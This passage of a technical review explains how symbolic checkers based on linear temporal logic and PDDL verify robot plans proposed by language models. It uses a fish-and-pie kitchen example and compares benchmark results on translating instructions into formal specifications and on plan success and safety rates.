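# Symbolic checkers for robots that follow instructions with language models: how much they help and where errors remain

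## How a language model and a symbolic checker divide the work

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to turn a sentence into a series of movements. Since about 2022, researchers have often given part of that job to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can interpret a loosely worded request and propose steps for carrying it out. Language models handle unexpected wording well, but they also make mistakes that are hard to predict, and a robot's mistakes can break things or hurt people. One common remedy is to pair the model with a *symbolic checker* (many papers call it a verifier), a program that tests the model's proposed plans or actions against explicit formal rules and allows only those that pass.

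Suppose a robot with one gripper can reach a counter, a table and an open fridge. A fish and a pie are on the counter. Someone tells the robot to put the fish in the fridge and the pie on the table, but not to pick up the pie before the fish is in the fridge. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this ordering rule to illustrate a safety module for household robots.

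### From a sentence to a movement

A language model, a person or both together turn the plain-text instruction into a *specification*, a formal statement of what the robot must achieve or must never do. Here the specification consists of a goal (fish in the fridge, pie on the table) and an ordering rule about the pie. Whoever writes it has to link each word to a particular object, place or state in the robot's surroundings, which roboticists call *grounding*. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, "fish" becomes a salmon and "fridge" becomes a freezer, and the choice of a freezer could matter to someone who wanted the fish fresh. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that designers usually choose a fixed set of symbols by hand and use ready-made detectors and controllers to connect those symbols to what the robot perceives and does.

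The checker also needs a *symbolic state*, a list of the facts that hold in the scene at a given moment, written as short statements such as at(fish, counter) and hand-empty. In simulation, a program can easily read these facts from the simulator. On a physical robot, recognition software usually has to derive them from camera images, joint sensors and stored maps, and it can be wrong.

The language model receives the instruction, a description of the scene and a list of the robot's skills. It returns a *plan*, a finite sequence of named actions applied to particular objects. In some systems the model returns the whole plan at once, and in others it returns one action at a time.

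The checker takes the plan, the specification, the symbolic state and a model of what each action does, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. Many systems send a rejected plan back to the language model for another attempt, which researchers call *reprompting*. The LLM-Modulo proposal bases its planning method on this loop. An accepted action goes to the robot's motion software, which turns "pick up the fish" into a reach, a grasp and a lift. After the action changes the scene, new sensor readings update the symbolic state.

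A language model can write the specification, propose the plan, or do both. The checker compares the plan with the specification, so it can catch a bad plan, but if the specification is wrong, it has no correct standard to compare against.

### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about order and time, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas start from statements that are true or false in a single state of the world, such as holding(pie). They combine these with *and*, *or* and *not* (written ¬), and with operators about time:

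- G p, "always p": p is true in every state. G ¬at(pie, floor) forbids any state in which the pie is on the floor.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true in at least one state, now or later. F at(fish, fridge) requires the fish to reach the fridge at some point.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that.

With these, the pie rule becomes

¬holding(pie) U at(fish, fridge)

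A plan takes the world through a finite series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The formula holds if there is some i such that the fish is in the fridge in sᵢ and the gripper is not holding the pie in any earlier state. Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, so checkers for robot plans often use LTLf, a variant for finite ones.

The operator U is stricter than the English sentence. It requires the fish to reach the fridge eventually, so a robot that left both dishes alone would break the rule. Under the weak form, W, the fish need never reach the fridge, as long as the robot leaves the pie alone for good. Yang and colleagues use U for the pie rule but W, in their appendix, for a sentence with the same structure ("don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf"). W seems the more natural reading of the pie rule, since putting the fish away is already part of the goal.

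A program can convert a formula of this kind into a *finite automaton*, a set of states with arrows between them. The automaton reads a sequence one item at a time and follows the matching arrow. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, do this for a robot that must not move a red block until it has placed a white one, which is the pie rule with different objects. For the pie, three states suffice:

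- *Waiting*: the fish is not yet in the fridge and the pie has stayed out of the gripper. The automaton begins here.
- *Released*: the fish has been in the fridge. The automaton never leaves this state, whatever happens to the pie.
- *Violated*: the pie was in the gripper before the fish got to the fridge. No arrow leads out of this state either.

A plan satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Released is accepting and Violated is not. Waiting is accepting for W but not for U, which is the only difference between the two. Converting a long formula can take a lot of computation because, in the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but a rule this short produces a tiny automaton.

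### What an action changes

LTL describes which sequences of states are acceptable. To work out which states a plan passes through, a checker needs a description of the actions. The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A PDDL description gives the initial state, the goal, and each action's *preconditions* (facts that must hold before it starts) and *effects* (facts it makes true or false). Picking up an object could look like this:

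```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x ?place)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty)
                     (at ?x ?place)
                     (reachable ?place))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (hand-empty))
               (not (at ?x ?place))))
```

The robot can pick up the fish from the counter only if its gripper is empty, the fish is on the counter and the counter is within reach. Afterwards, the robot is holding the fish, its gripper is no longer empty and the fish is no longer on the counter. All other facts stay the same. A matching put-down action requires the robot to be holding the object and the destination to be within reach. Afterwards, the object is in its new place and the gripper is empty.

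With such definitions, a program can step through a plan without moving the robot. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) follows textbooks in calling a plan *executable* if every action's preconditions hold in the state where that action starts, and *valid* if the goal also holds in the final state. Ordering rules, a further requirement, can be written as LTL formulas alongside the PDDL description or, since version 3 of PDDL, in the description itself. For example, `(sometime-before (holding pie) (at fish fridge))` requires the fish to have been in the fridge before the robot holds the pie.

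### Two plans checked by hand

Both plans below start with the two dishes on the counter and the gripper empty. The automaton reads this initial state, then the state after each action.

| Step | Good plan | Automaton | Bad plan | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Waiting | – | Waiting |
| 1 | pick up fish | Waiting | pick up pie | Violated |
| 2 | put fish in fridge | Released | put pie on table | Violated |
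| 3 | pick up pie | Released | pick up fish | Violated |
| 4 | put pie on table | Released | put fish in fridge | Violated |

Both plans satisfy the preconditions of every action, since the gripper is empty before each pick-up and holds the right dish before each put-down. Both also end with the fish in the fridge and the pie on the table, so a checker that tested only the preconditions and the goal would pass the bad plan. Only the automaton distinguishes the two plans, and it does so after one action.

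*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training small planning models for robots, runs the checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. Output that the checker cannot parse, or that names an unknown object or action, is a format error. The checker then looks for precondition violations, safety violations and goal failures, in that order. A plan that passes every check counts as a success. The bad plan above would count as a safety violation. A plan that reached for the pie with the fish still in the gripper would count as a precondition violation, and the checker would stop before testing the ordering rule. The count of safety violations can therefore be low partly because some plans failed an earlier check.

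### What a sound checker guarantees

A checker is *sound* if, given its model of the world, it never accepts a plan that breaks the specification. More exactly, let s₀ be the initial symbolic state, M the model of the actions and φ the specification. If a sound checker accepts a plan, the states the plan passes through from s₀ under M satisfy φ. This holds whatever produced the plan, so switching to a worse language model cannot weaken the guarantee, though it should lead to more rejections.

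Soundness restricts only what a checker accepts, so a checker that rejected every plan would be sound. A checker is *complete* if it accepts every plan that satisfies the specification. A checker can be both sound and complete when plans are finite and the model is explicit. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a plan validator with a formal proof that it accepts a plan exactly when the plan is valid under the planning language's definition.

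The guarantee is about s₀, M and φ, which are descriptions. It applies to the actual fish and pie only if two conditions hold.

One is that the specification means what the person intended. A formally valid specification that means something else is a *translation error*. The pie rule leaves room for one. A robot could put the fish in the fridge, take it out again and then pick up the pie, and the automaton would stay in Released. If the speaker wanted the fish kept cold, the robot has satisfied the formula without doing what the speaker wanted. A related problem is that no checker tests for rules that nobody wrote. *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks for agents that run on vision-language models, suggests that this matters in practice. The agents' main weakness in its results was recognising hazards on their own, and they had less trouble following safety conditions that someone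 had spelled out.

The other condition is that the symbolic state is true at the start and after each action. A false or missing fact in it is a *state error*. Suppose the recognition software mistakes a bag of ice for the fish and reports at(fish, fridge). The automaton then starts in Released, and the checker accepts a two-step plan that moves the pie and never touches the fish. The checker is working correctly, because the plan is correct for the scene as described. The action model can introduce the same kind of error. If the fish slips out of the gripper on the way to the fridge, the listed effect of put-down does not occur, and every later prediction starts from a false fact.

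If either condition fails, the checker can accept a wrong plan (a *false acceptance*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*).

Some papers explicitly assume that the checker has a correct description of the state. Yang and colleagues assume perfect truth values and a perfect model of how actions change the state. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that their control program never starts an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever plan a language model proposes. The proof assumes that any definite sensor reading is correct, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing changes between the last equipment reading and the action. The program marks each fact as true, false or undecided. Apart from a core of trusted survey data, it settles facts only by physical measurement, never by the language model's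 assertions or the inventory record. In 21,000 simulated trials with error-free observations, the program executed no hazardous action. Engineers then have to qualify sensors rather than verify a neural network, which looks much more tractable, though the guarantee depends on the sensors' accuracy.

Better sensing of symbolic facts would still not close the gap between a formal model and the physical world, which Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call the *abstraction gap* in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*. They point out that a formally verified plan does not guarantee safe contact. A plan made of pick-ups and put-downs contains no information about grip force or whether the robot's elbow will hit the fridge door.

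### When the check happens

A checker can act on a finished plan, on each action as the language model generates it, or on each action just before the robot executes it.

Checking a finished plan allows all its steps to be considered together. A requirement such as "the fish must eventually reach the fridge" is easy to test once the last step is known, and rejecting the plan wastes only computation because nothing has moved yet. However, every state after the first is a prediction.

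A check during generation advances the automaton with each proposed action and discards any action that would lead to Violated. The language model then has to choose again at step one of the bad plan, before it adds three more steps. Safety Chip, a module built by Yang and colleagues, works this way. *Constrained decoding* instead adjusts the probabilities of the next words as the model generates them. Only blocking forbidden words can leave the model with no valid way to finish the plan. For example, if the robot may take only four actions, opening a drawer first breaks no rule but leaves too few actions to put both dishes away. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies constrained decoding to robot plans. It builds on a technique that weights each possible continuation by the estimated probability that it leads to a complete output within the constraints.

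A check just before execution can use fresh measurements. If the robot has dropped the fish on the floor, a new camera image shows that the fish never reached the fridge, so the automaton is still in Waiting and the checker blocks the action with the pie. Neither of the earlier checks could have caught this if the model wrote the whole plan before the robot moved. But a check this late may stop the robot partway through a task that it then has no permitted way to finish. Fresh measurement also takes time, so Huang and colleagues let a reversible action go ahead unless some precondition is known to be false, but make an irreversible one wait until measurement or trusted data confirms every precondition.

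Surveys divide these stages differently. Kim and colleagues separate planning, action generation and execution, which is close to the division here. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) groups all action-by-action checks as "runtime" and adds a category for analysis after the task is over. Such analysis can help with audits or later training but cannot prevent harm. Of the 38 studies in the review, 15 concern checks before execution, 8 concern checks at runtime and 6 concern checks afterwards; the other 9 fit none of these categories.

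### Scoring the result

The *success rate* is the share of tasks in which the robot reaches the goal. The *safety rate* is the share of tasks that it completes or stops without breaking a safety rule. The bad plan above raises the success rate and lowers the safety rate, and a robot that refuses to move does the opposite. The *safe success rate* is the share of tasks in which the robot reaches the goal without breaking a safety rule.

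The table gives invented results for four robots that each attempt the kitchen task 100 times, under the weak form of the pie rule.

| Robot | Goal reached, rule kept | Goal reached, rule broken | Goal missed, rule kept | Goal missed, rule broken | Success rate | Safety rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 40 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
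| All-or-nothing | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mixed | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 40% |

All-or-nothing and Mixed have the same success rate and the same safety rate, but All-or-nothing succeeds safely in 70 attempts and Mixed in 40. If the success rate is a and the safety rate is b, the safe success rate can range from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b. When a paper publishes only the two separate rates, as Yang and colleagues do, readers can calculate this range but usually not the safe success rate itself. Idle's perfect safety rate depends on the choice of W. Under U, where every run must finish in an accepting state, it would fall to zero.

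Real robots' success and safety scores also diverge. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tested vision-language models on embodied tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest success rate but reached the goal unsafely in 40.99% of its runs. On *IS-Bench*, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but cut their average success rate by 9.4%. *SafeMind* (2025) also measures how often the agent avoids the hazard and still carries out the instruction, because an agent that rejects every task can otherwise look very safe.

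Comparing such figures across papers takes some care. "SR" stands for safety rate in *SafeMind* and for success rate in *IS-Bench*. In *SafeMind* a language model judges whether a run was safe, whereas Yang and colleagues use the automaton to determine this. Safety rates also depend on the choice of rules. Xu and colleagues keep a test problem only if its rule rejects the plan an ordinary planner would have produced but allows another plan that works. Without such a filter, a safety rate may be high only because the robot would have kept most of the rules anyway.

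## Turning an instruction into a formal rule about real objects

To enforce the pie rule, a checker needs the formula ¬holding(pie) U at(fish, fridge), but people give instructions in sentences. The simplest way to translate a sentence into a formula is to ask a language model to do it in one step. The model then has to work out both the logical structure of the sentence ("not this until that") and which of the robot's symbols stand for the pie, the fish and the fridge. Many systems handle these two different tasks separately.

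### Translating with placeholders

Lang2LTL, which Jason Xinyu Liu and colleagues presented in 2023, is a well-known system of this kind. They designed it for commands in places where the robot has not worked before. Adapted to the pie rule, the procedure has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to something in the robot's world. Here they are "pick up the pie" and "the fish is in the fridge".
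2. The system matches each phrase to something the robot already knows about, which gives holding(pie) and at(fish, fridge).
3. Placeholders replace the phrases, leaving "don't *a* before *b*", and a model translates this shorter sentence into ¬a U b.
4. The system puts the matched facts back in place of *a* and *b*.

English, Walker and colleagues (2025) explain in *GinSign* that Lang2LTL uses embeddings for the matching. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares each phrase's embedding with those of the entries in a labelled map and picks the closest. Researchers call a formula with placeholders *lifted*, and call it *grounded* once the placeholders are filled in.

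Step 3 is much easier than translating the original sentence, because "don't *a* before *b*" has the same form in a kitchen, a warehouse or a spacecraft, so a model can learn it once. But a mistake in step 2 produces a well-formed formula about the wrong object, and the later steps cannot detect it.

*LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. et al., 2025) matches the objects first and then has the model write a short Python program instead of writing the formula directly. The robot explores the building beforehand and makes a map that labels each occupied spot with a class, such as table or umbrella. A language model rewrites the instruction using the identifiers of those classes. It then writes code that calls ready-made functions such as ltl_and(a, b), and running the code prints the formula. Language models are trained on far more Python than temporal logic, and the functions supply the parentheses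 and operators that models tend to drop. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again. The resulting formula always has valid syntax, though it can still mean the wrong thing.

The available facts also limit which instructions a translator can express correctly. In LTLCodeGen, a fact is true when the robot is within a set distance of any object of the right class. That is enough for "go to a desk." But if the map has only one class for desks, "go to Anna's desk, not Tom's" has no correct formula, so a translator that always returns a formula will return a wrong one.

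### Two valid readings of one sentence

Step 3 can go wrong even when the sentence is short and the matching is perfect, because the same English words can call for the strong "until" (U) or the weak one (W). The basic grammar of LTL has no symbol for W, so a translator has to spell it out:

(¬holding(pie) U at(fish, fridge)) ∨ G ¬holding(pie)

In words, either the strong rule holds or the robot never picks up the pie. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists a benchmark sentence with this structure, but its English includes the second half explicitly ("or always c holds"), which people seldom do when talking to a robot.

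Suppose the pie rule is a standing rule of the household, and one evening someone asks the robot for a glass of water.

| What the robot does | Strong rule (U) | Weak rule (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the fish in the fridge, then picks up the pie | Kept | Kept |
| Picks up the pie first | Broken | Broken |
| Fetches the water and touches neither dish | Broken | Kept |

The formulas differ only in the last row. If the household meant the weak rule and the translator wrote the strong one, the checker will refuse every plan that fetches the water and leaves the fish alone. A planner looking for an acceptable plan will then put the fish away, although nobody asked for that. If someone did want the fish in the fridge tonight and the translator wrote the weak rule, the result is a false acceptance, because the weak formula lets the robot do nothing. A parser, which checks a formula's syntax, accepts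 both formulas and so catches neither mistake.

Ma and colleagues describe a similar error with the word "unless" in a real aerospace requirement. When a navigation system works with two inertial modules, it must output a weighted average of their angles unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o treated "unless" as "and not", so its formula requires the average at every moment when two modules are in use and neither exception holds. In the experts' formula, once two modules are in use, the system must keep averaging until one of the exceptions occurs. If two-module operation ends before either exception occurs, only the experts' formula still requires the average.

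The experts' formula is open to question too. It uses the strong U, so it also requires the system to eventually switch to a single module or regain GPS, which the English sentence does not seem to require. If both modules kept working and GPS never came back during a flight, the system could follow the sentence exactly and still violate the reference formula. The weak form looks like the better translation here. The strong form remained even after two people had translated each requirement independently, experts had discussed the disagreements, and a senior engineer had reviewed the result. Some of what studies count as translation error may therefore be disagreement about what the English meant.

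### How many valid specifications are wrong

Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that tracks the Sun and one that manages propulsion, and asked GPT-4o to translate them into formulas without examples. A parser accepted 100 of the formulas (89.3%), but experts judged only 49 (43.8%) to be correct. The 12 invalid formulas do little harm because software rejects them immediately. The 51 valid but incorrect formulas are more dangerous because a checker will enforce them like any other rule.

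GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the individual facts in these requirements, so its main difficulty was combining them. Ma and colleagues' method, Req2LTL, therefore leaves less of the combining to the model. The model breaks the requirement down into a tree, starting with the outermost condition ("in navigation mode, always...") and working inwards to single facts. A program checks that the tree is well formed, and fixed rules convert it into LTL. With GPT-4o, every formula was valid and 88.4% were correct. With DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, 86.6% were correct. Accuracy fell to 65.2% when GPT-4o wrote the formula directly from the text, so the tree accounts for much of the gain. Building the tree in a single step lowered accuracy further, to 58.9%.

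At 88.4% accuracy, 13 of the 112 formulas were wrong, and a parser would catch none of them. Ma and colleagues strongly recommend that an engineer inspect the tree when a requirement is safety-critical, but they measured these scores without human help. People often give robots instructions with explicit time limits, such as responding within five seconds, but the study left out requirements of this kind because plain LTL cannot express them.

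The same method did better on three older benchmarks, which had simpler sentences with placeholders already in place. It matched the reference formula in 94.5% to 96.7% of cases, even though a correct formula written differently counted as a miss. The sentences averaged 15.3 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 43.7 in the aerospace set, and 9.8% had two or more layers of nested conditions, compared with 63.2%. An error rate for "translation into LTL" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of sentences were translated.

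For PDDL, the gap between valid and correct was once even wider. Planetarium, a benchmark by Max Zuo and colleagues, has a model write the initial state and goal of a planning problem in one of three known domains. A program then tests whether the result is equivalent to a reference version. Dantas and colleagues, citing an earlier survey, report that GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but correct PDDL only 24.8% of the time. The best model with extra training on the task was correct 34.2% of the time. People still cite these numbers when arguing about whether language models can write specifications, but the numbers come from models from around 2024 that had one attempt and no tools.

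### What newer models achieve with tools

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a workflow like a programmer's. The model receives a plain description of a planning domain and a problem, along with the names of the actions, and has to supply the rest, including every precondition and effect. Over up to 50 turns, it can create, read and edit PDDL files and call a planner, which returns either a plan or clues as to why none exists. The system rejects any edit that introduces a syntax error.

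The most interesting tool is a second language model that reviews the plan. It receives the original description and the plan but not the PDDL, so that it checks whether the steps make sense instead of following the logic of the PDDL. In one test domain, a robot arm sorts coloured rings stacked on pegs. Models often write PDDL that lets the arm take a ring from underneath another. The description doesn't explicitly forbid this, but a reader who pictures the scene can see that it is impossible.

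Laule and colleagues tested the method on 106 problems in four domains that they had set aside. A simulator ran each plan and counted it as a success if every action was possible and the goal was met at the end.

| Method, all with DeepSeek v4 Flash | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 89.6% |
| PDDLCoder without the plan reviewer | 68.9% |
| PDDLCoder with its steps in a fixed order | 56.6% |
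| NL2Plan, an earlier method that writes PDDL | 45.3% |
| Direct planning, no PDDL | 74.5% |

PDDLCoder produced no invalid PDDL. Of its 11 failures, 2 ended without a plan and 9 with a plan that did not work. Without the reviewer, the number of plans that did not work rose to 28. Memorised solutions probably do not explain the success, because the method solved 93.3% of the problems in the ring domain, which was new. The choice of model mattered a great deal. With the same tools, Gemma 4 31b solved 61.3% of the problems and Llama 4 Scout solved none. Laule and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance could account for small differences.

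The 89.6% and Planetarium's 24.8% measure different things, so the difference between them isn't evidence of progress. Planetarium tests whether a specification is equivalent to the right one, while the simulator tests whether one plan works, and a faulty specification can still yield a working plan. For example, a model might omit the rule that put-down requires the destination to be within reach. If every shelf in the problem is within reach, the planner's plan will succeed and the omission will go unnoticed. A checker that later uses the same description on another plan could approve placing a dish on a shelf the robot cannot reach. Specifications for checking plans must therefore be correct for plans that haven't been proposed yet, which is a harder standard than PDDLCoder's test applies.

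The formal language also affects the results. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) study tasks in which actions take different amounts of time and can overlap, as in cooking a meal. They call translating such a task for an external solver *auto-formalization*. They compared two target languages: PDDL2.1, which adds durations to PDDL, and the input of CP-SAT, a general solver for scheduling and similar problems. In their largest test, tasks had 5 to 100 actions, and a schedule counted as correct only if it obeyed every constraint and took the shortest possible time.

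Specifications for CP-SAT led to correct schedules in 94% of cases on average, and in 83% of cases with 100 actions. Those in PDDL2.1 averaged 5% and fell to zero at 80 actions. When the models wrote schedules without a solver, accuracy dropped from 96% at 5 actions to 5% at 100. The PDDL2.1 files contained only about a tenth of the required dependencies between actions. To express one dependency in PDDL, the model has to create a fact, make it an effect of one action and a precondition of another, and use the same name for it throughout. For CP-SAT, it only has to write that one action starts after another ends.

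PDDL can outperform CP-SAT. On Robotouille, an older set of ten simulated kitchen tasks, PDDL2.1 specifications solved 17.5%, while CP-SAT specifications solved none. Zhang and colleagues blame the simulator's low-level bookkeeping, and the CP-SAT score rose to 98.8% in a version they built without it. But a household robot has to keep track of what is on the counter and in its gripper, so the original result may matter more for robots than they suggest.

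They also changed the task while the plan was running, for example by adding a dish or altering a constraint. CP-SAT's accuracy fell to 46.1%. It recovered to 84.5% when the model rewrote only the constraints that the change affected and kept the finished and running actions as they were. People often revise a request halfway through, so a translator also needs to handle changes after the plan has started.

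Both teams used fairly small or openly available models. Stronger ones would probably do better, especially at reviewing plans, where Laule and colleagues saw large differences between models.

### Matching phrases to things in a new environment

Published scores for translation into LTL often exceed 90% and sometimes reach 100%, but most measure only step 3 of the procedure, the translation of a sentence that already has placeholders. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier benchmarks either supplied the correct matches or had no formal list of things to match. It introduces VLTL-Bench, which measures each step separately and all of them together.

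VLTL-Bench has three simulated settings: a warehouse, a search-and-rescue site and a set of traffic lights. A program generates the sentences from 43 templates and varies the names of the objects. In the warehouse, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass), and "long chair" has to be matched to a bench. Each sentence comes with its placeholder version, its formula in both lifted and grounded form, one sequence of events that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

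The same group then developed GinSign, which concentrates on step 2. It uses BERT, a small language model, to choose from a list. GinSign first picks the action, such as *deliver*, from the few the robot can perform. Because *deliver* takes an item and a location, it then considers only items for the first slot and only locations for the second. In the warehouse, it chooses among 5 actions and then among the objects or places of the right type, instead of choosing once among all possible combinations.

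English and colleagues compared GinSign with three other systems. NL2LTL is a software package that prompts a language model with templates. NL2TL replaces phrases with placeholders and translates with a fine-tuned model. Neither has a matching step, so English and colleagues added one that prompts a GPT model. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas, first with placeholders and then with real objects.

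| Setting | NL2LTL | NL2TL | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 43.6 → 38.4 | 98.7 → 60.1 | 100 → 73.6 | 100 → 98.3 |
| Search and rescue | 41.8 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 54.4 | 100 → 59.0 | 100 → 93.4 |
| Warehouse | 42.6 → 26.2 | 99.0 → 46.2 | 100 → 38.8 | 100 → 95.0 |

Lang2LTL got every logical structure right, but more than 60% of its warehouse formulas referred to the wrong objects. It identifies objects by comparing embeddings, which works when the instruction and the map use similar words. The warehouse instructions were deliberately worded differently from the map.

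The second figures for NL2TL may even be too high. In the warehouse, the best prompt matched all the phrases correctly in only 13.0% of sentences, which is hard to reconcile with 46.2% of formulas being correct. Exactly 46.2% of formulas also gave the right result on both sample sequences, so the published figure may come from this easier test. A wrong formula can pass it. For example, if the two samples for the pie rule were "fish first" and "pie first", both the strong and the weak version would pass.

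GinSign's scores of 93% and above apply to settings whose objects and actions appeared in its training. The researchers also trained it on two settings and tested its matching on the third. Its accuracy in choosing the right object or place was still at least 94%, but its F1, a stricter score that counts both false matches and missed ones, was 61% to 68%, compared with 91% to 98% in familiar settings. A formula usually contains several facts, and one wrong match makes the whole formula wrong. GinSign also needs a complete, fixed list of the things in its surroundings. In a home, that list changes daily and has to come from perception software, which makes its own errors.

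Translation failed at different steps in the aerospace study and VLTL-Bench, probably because the sentences were different. Engineers write long, deeply nested sentences but call each component by its name, and GPT-4o found nearly all the facts in the aerospace study but combined them badly. VLTL-Bench has short templated sentences with unfamiliar names for things. There, the combining was almost perfect but the matching failed. Someone instructing a household robot may well use a string of exceptions along with a vague phrase like "that thing by the sink", and neither study shows how a translator would handle that.

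### Does the error rate stay above ten percent?

Dantas and colleagues write that no study reports a rate of translation errors, which they call "semantic errors", below 10% for open-ended task domains. If they are right, these errors limit every checker that relies on automatic translation, however good the checker is.

The only study they cite for it, by Ma and colleagues, offers thin support. It found 88.4% accuracy, with 13 errors in 112 requirements, an error rate of 11.6%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 19%, so the true error rate could be below 10% even on the same kind of material. The requirements, which are for two spacecraft systems, are difficult but hardly open-ended, since they concern a fixed set of components and operating modes.

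In closed domains, where the vocabulary is fixed and known, error rates below 10% are easy to find. Req2LTL's was between 3.3% and 5.5% on the three simpler benchmarks, and GinSign's was between 1.7% and 6.6% with the matching included. The statement excludes such domains, so these results do not refute it, but they show that 10% is not a natural floor for translation errors. Harder sentences can raise the rate even when the vocabulary is fixed. On 36 difficult sentences, nl2spec went from 44.4% correct to 86.1% once users could clarify what they meant, which still left 5 wrong.

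PDDLCoder comes closest to a test on unfamiliar domains, because its model had to build each domain from a description. It failed on 10.4% of the problems, or 8.5% if the two cases without a plan don't count as failures. Some of these failures may not be errors in the PDDL, because a separate language model converts each plan into the simulator's format. When Laule and colleagues gave that model plans from the reference PDDL, 1.9% of them failed. Whether PDDLCoder is above or below the threshold depends on which failures are counted, and both rates measure whether the plans work, not whether the specifications are correct.

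Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for their nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. They give seven of the nine the lowest rating, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The claim that 24.8% to 34.2% of PDDL translations are correct is one of the seven, because it rests on a single benchmark that they know through another survey. They rate the claim that over 90% of LTL translations have valid syntax as Moderate. The ten percent statement is not among the nine, but by the same criteria its rating would presumably be no higher than the PDDL claim's, because it also depends on one study in a narrow domain.

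The review's quality check weakens the statement further. In September 2026, three of its authors screened a fresh set of search results to test whether they agreed on what to include. All three rejected the study by Ma and colleagues because it translates requirements in general and involves no agent that makes plans. The study stayed in because the review's category for translation into formal languages depends on work of this type. The three also accepted ten papers that the original search had missed. The review's 38 studies also omit VLTL-Bench, GinSign and PDDLCoder. The phrase "no study" therefore applies only to a fairly small and incomplete collection.

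The statement is best read as a report of missing evidence, which is hard to produce. To measure a semantic error rate, researchers need correct formulas to compare against, and they can write those only after deciding which objects, facts and actions exist. Dantas and colleagues point out that this is circular in a new domain, where the only formal description may be the one under test. A simulator like the one Laule and colleagues use avoids part of the problem because it evaluates what happens and needs no reference formula. But theirs checks only whether the actions are possible and the goal is reached. To test a rule like the one about the pie, it would also have to detect when a robot reached the goal in a way the speaker had ruled out.

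## Checking a finished plan and asking for another

Even with a correct specification and an accurate description of the kitchen, a language model can propose the bad plan from the fish-and-pie example, in which the robot reaches for the pie first. Many systems therefore check the whole plan before the robot moves and reprompt the model if the plan fails the check.

### Propose, check, reprompt, stop

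A typical loop has six steps:

1. A program puts the task, the scene, the robot's actions and an example of the required format into a prompt.
2. The language model returns a complete plan.
3. A parser tests whether the plan has the right format.
4. The checker steps through the plan and tests the preconditions, the rules and the goal. If everything passes, the loop stops and the robot gets the plan.
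5. If a test fails, a program writes a new prompt. It contains the original task, the rejected plan and sometimes the reason, such as "step 1 picks up the pie before the fish is in the fridge". The loop then returns to step 2.
6. Once the model has used up a fixed number of attempts, often 10 or 15, the loop stops without a plan.

With a sound checker, a plan that breaks the specification never gets past step 4. The remaining failures all happen at step 6, where the robot has no plan and stays put. That is usually the safer way to fail, but it doesn't show whether no valid plan exists or the model just hasn't found a valid one, because the checker only checks the plans it receives.

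The best-known version of this loop is LLM-Modulo, which researchers at Arizona State University proposed in 2024. They argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidate plans because they had absorbed so much approximate knowledge. LLM-Modulo therefore uses a set of checkers, called critics, to test whether a plan is correct.

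The main alternative is to let a classical planner search for the plan, as PDDLCoder does. A planner is limited to constraints that its input language can express and its search can handle. A critic only has to test a finished plan, so it is usually much easier to write. A system can also combine several critics that each test a different kind of rule.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested LLM-Modulo on four scheduling tasks. The system had to plan a full itinerary with flights, meals and rooms within a budget (Travel Planner), order visits to as many as ten cities (Trip Planning), schedule meetings with friends around town (Meeting Planning), and find a time when several people are free (Calendar Scheduling). The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with up to ten.

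| Task (number of problems) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner (180) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip Planning (1,600) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting Planning (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar Scheduling (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

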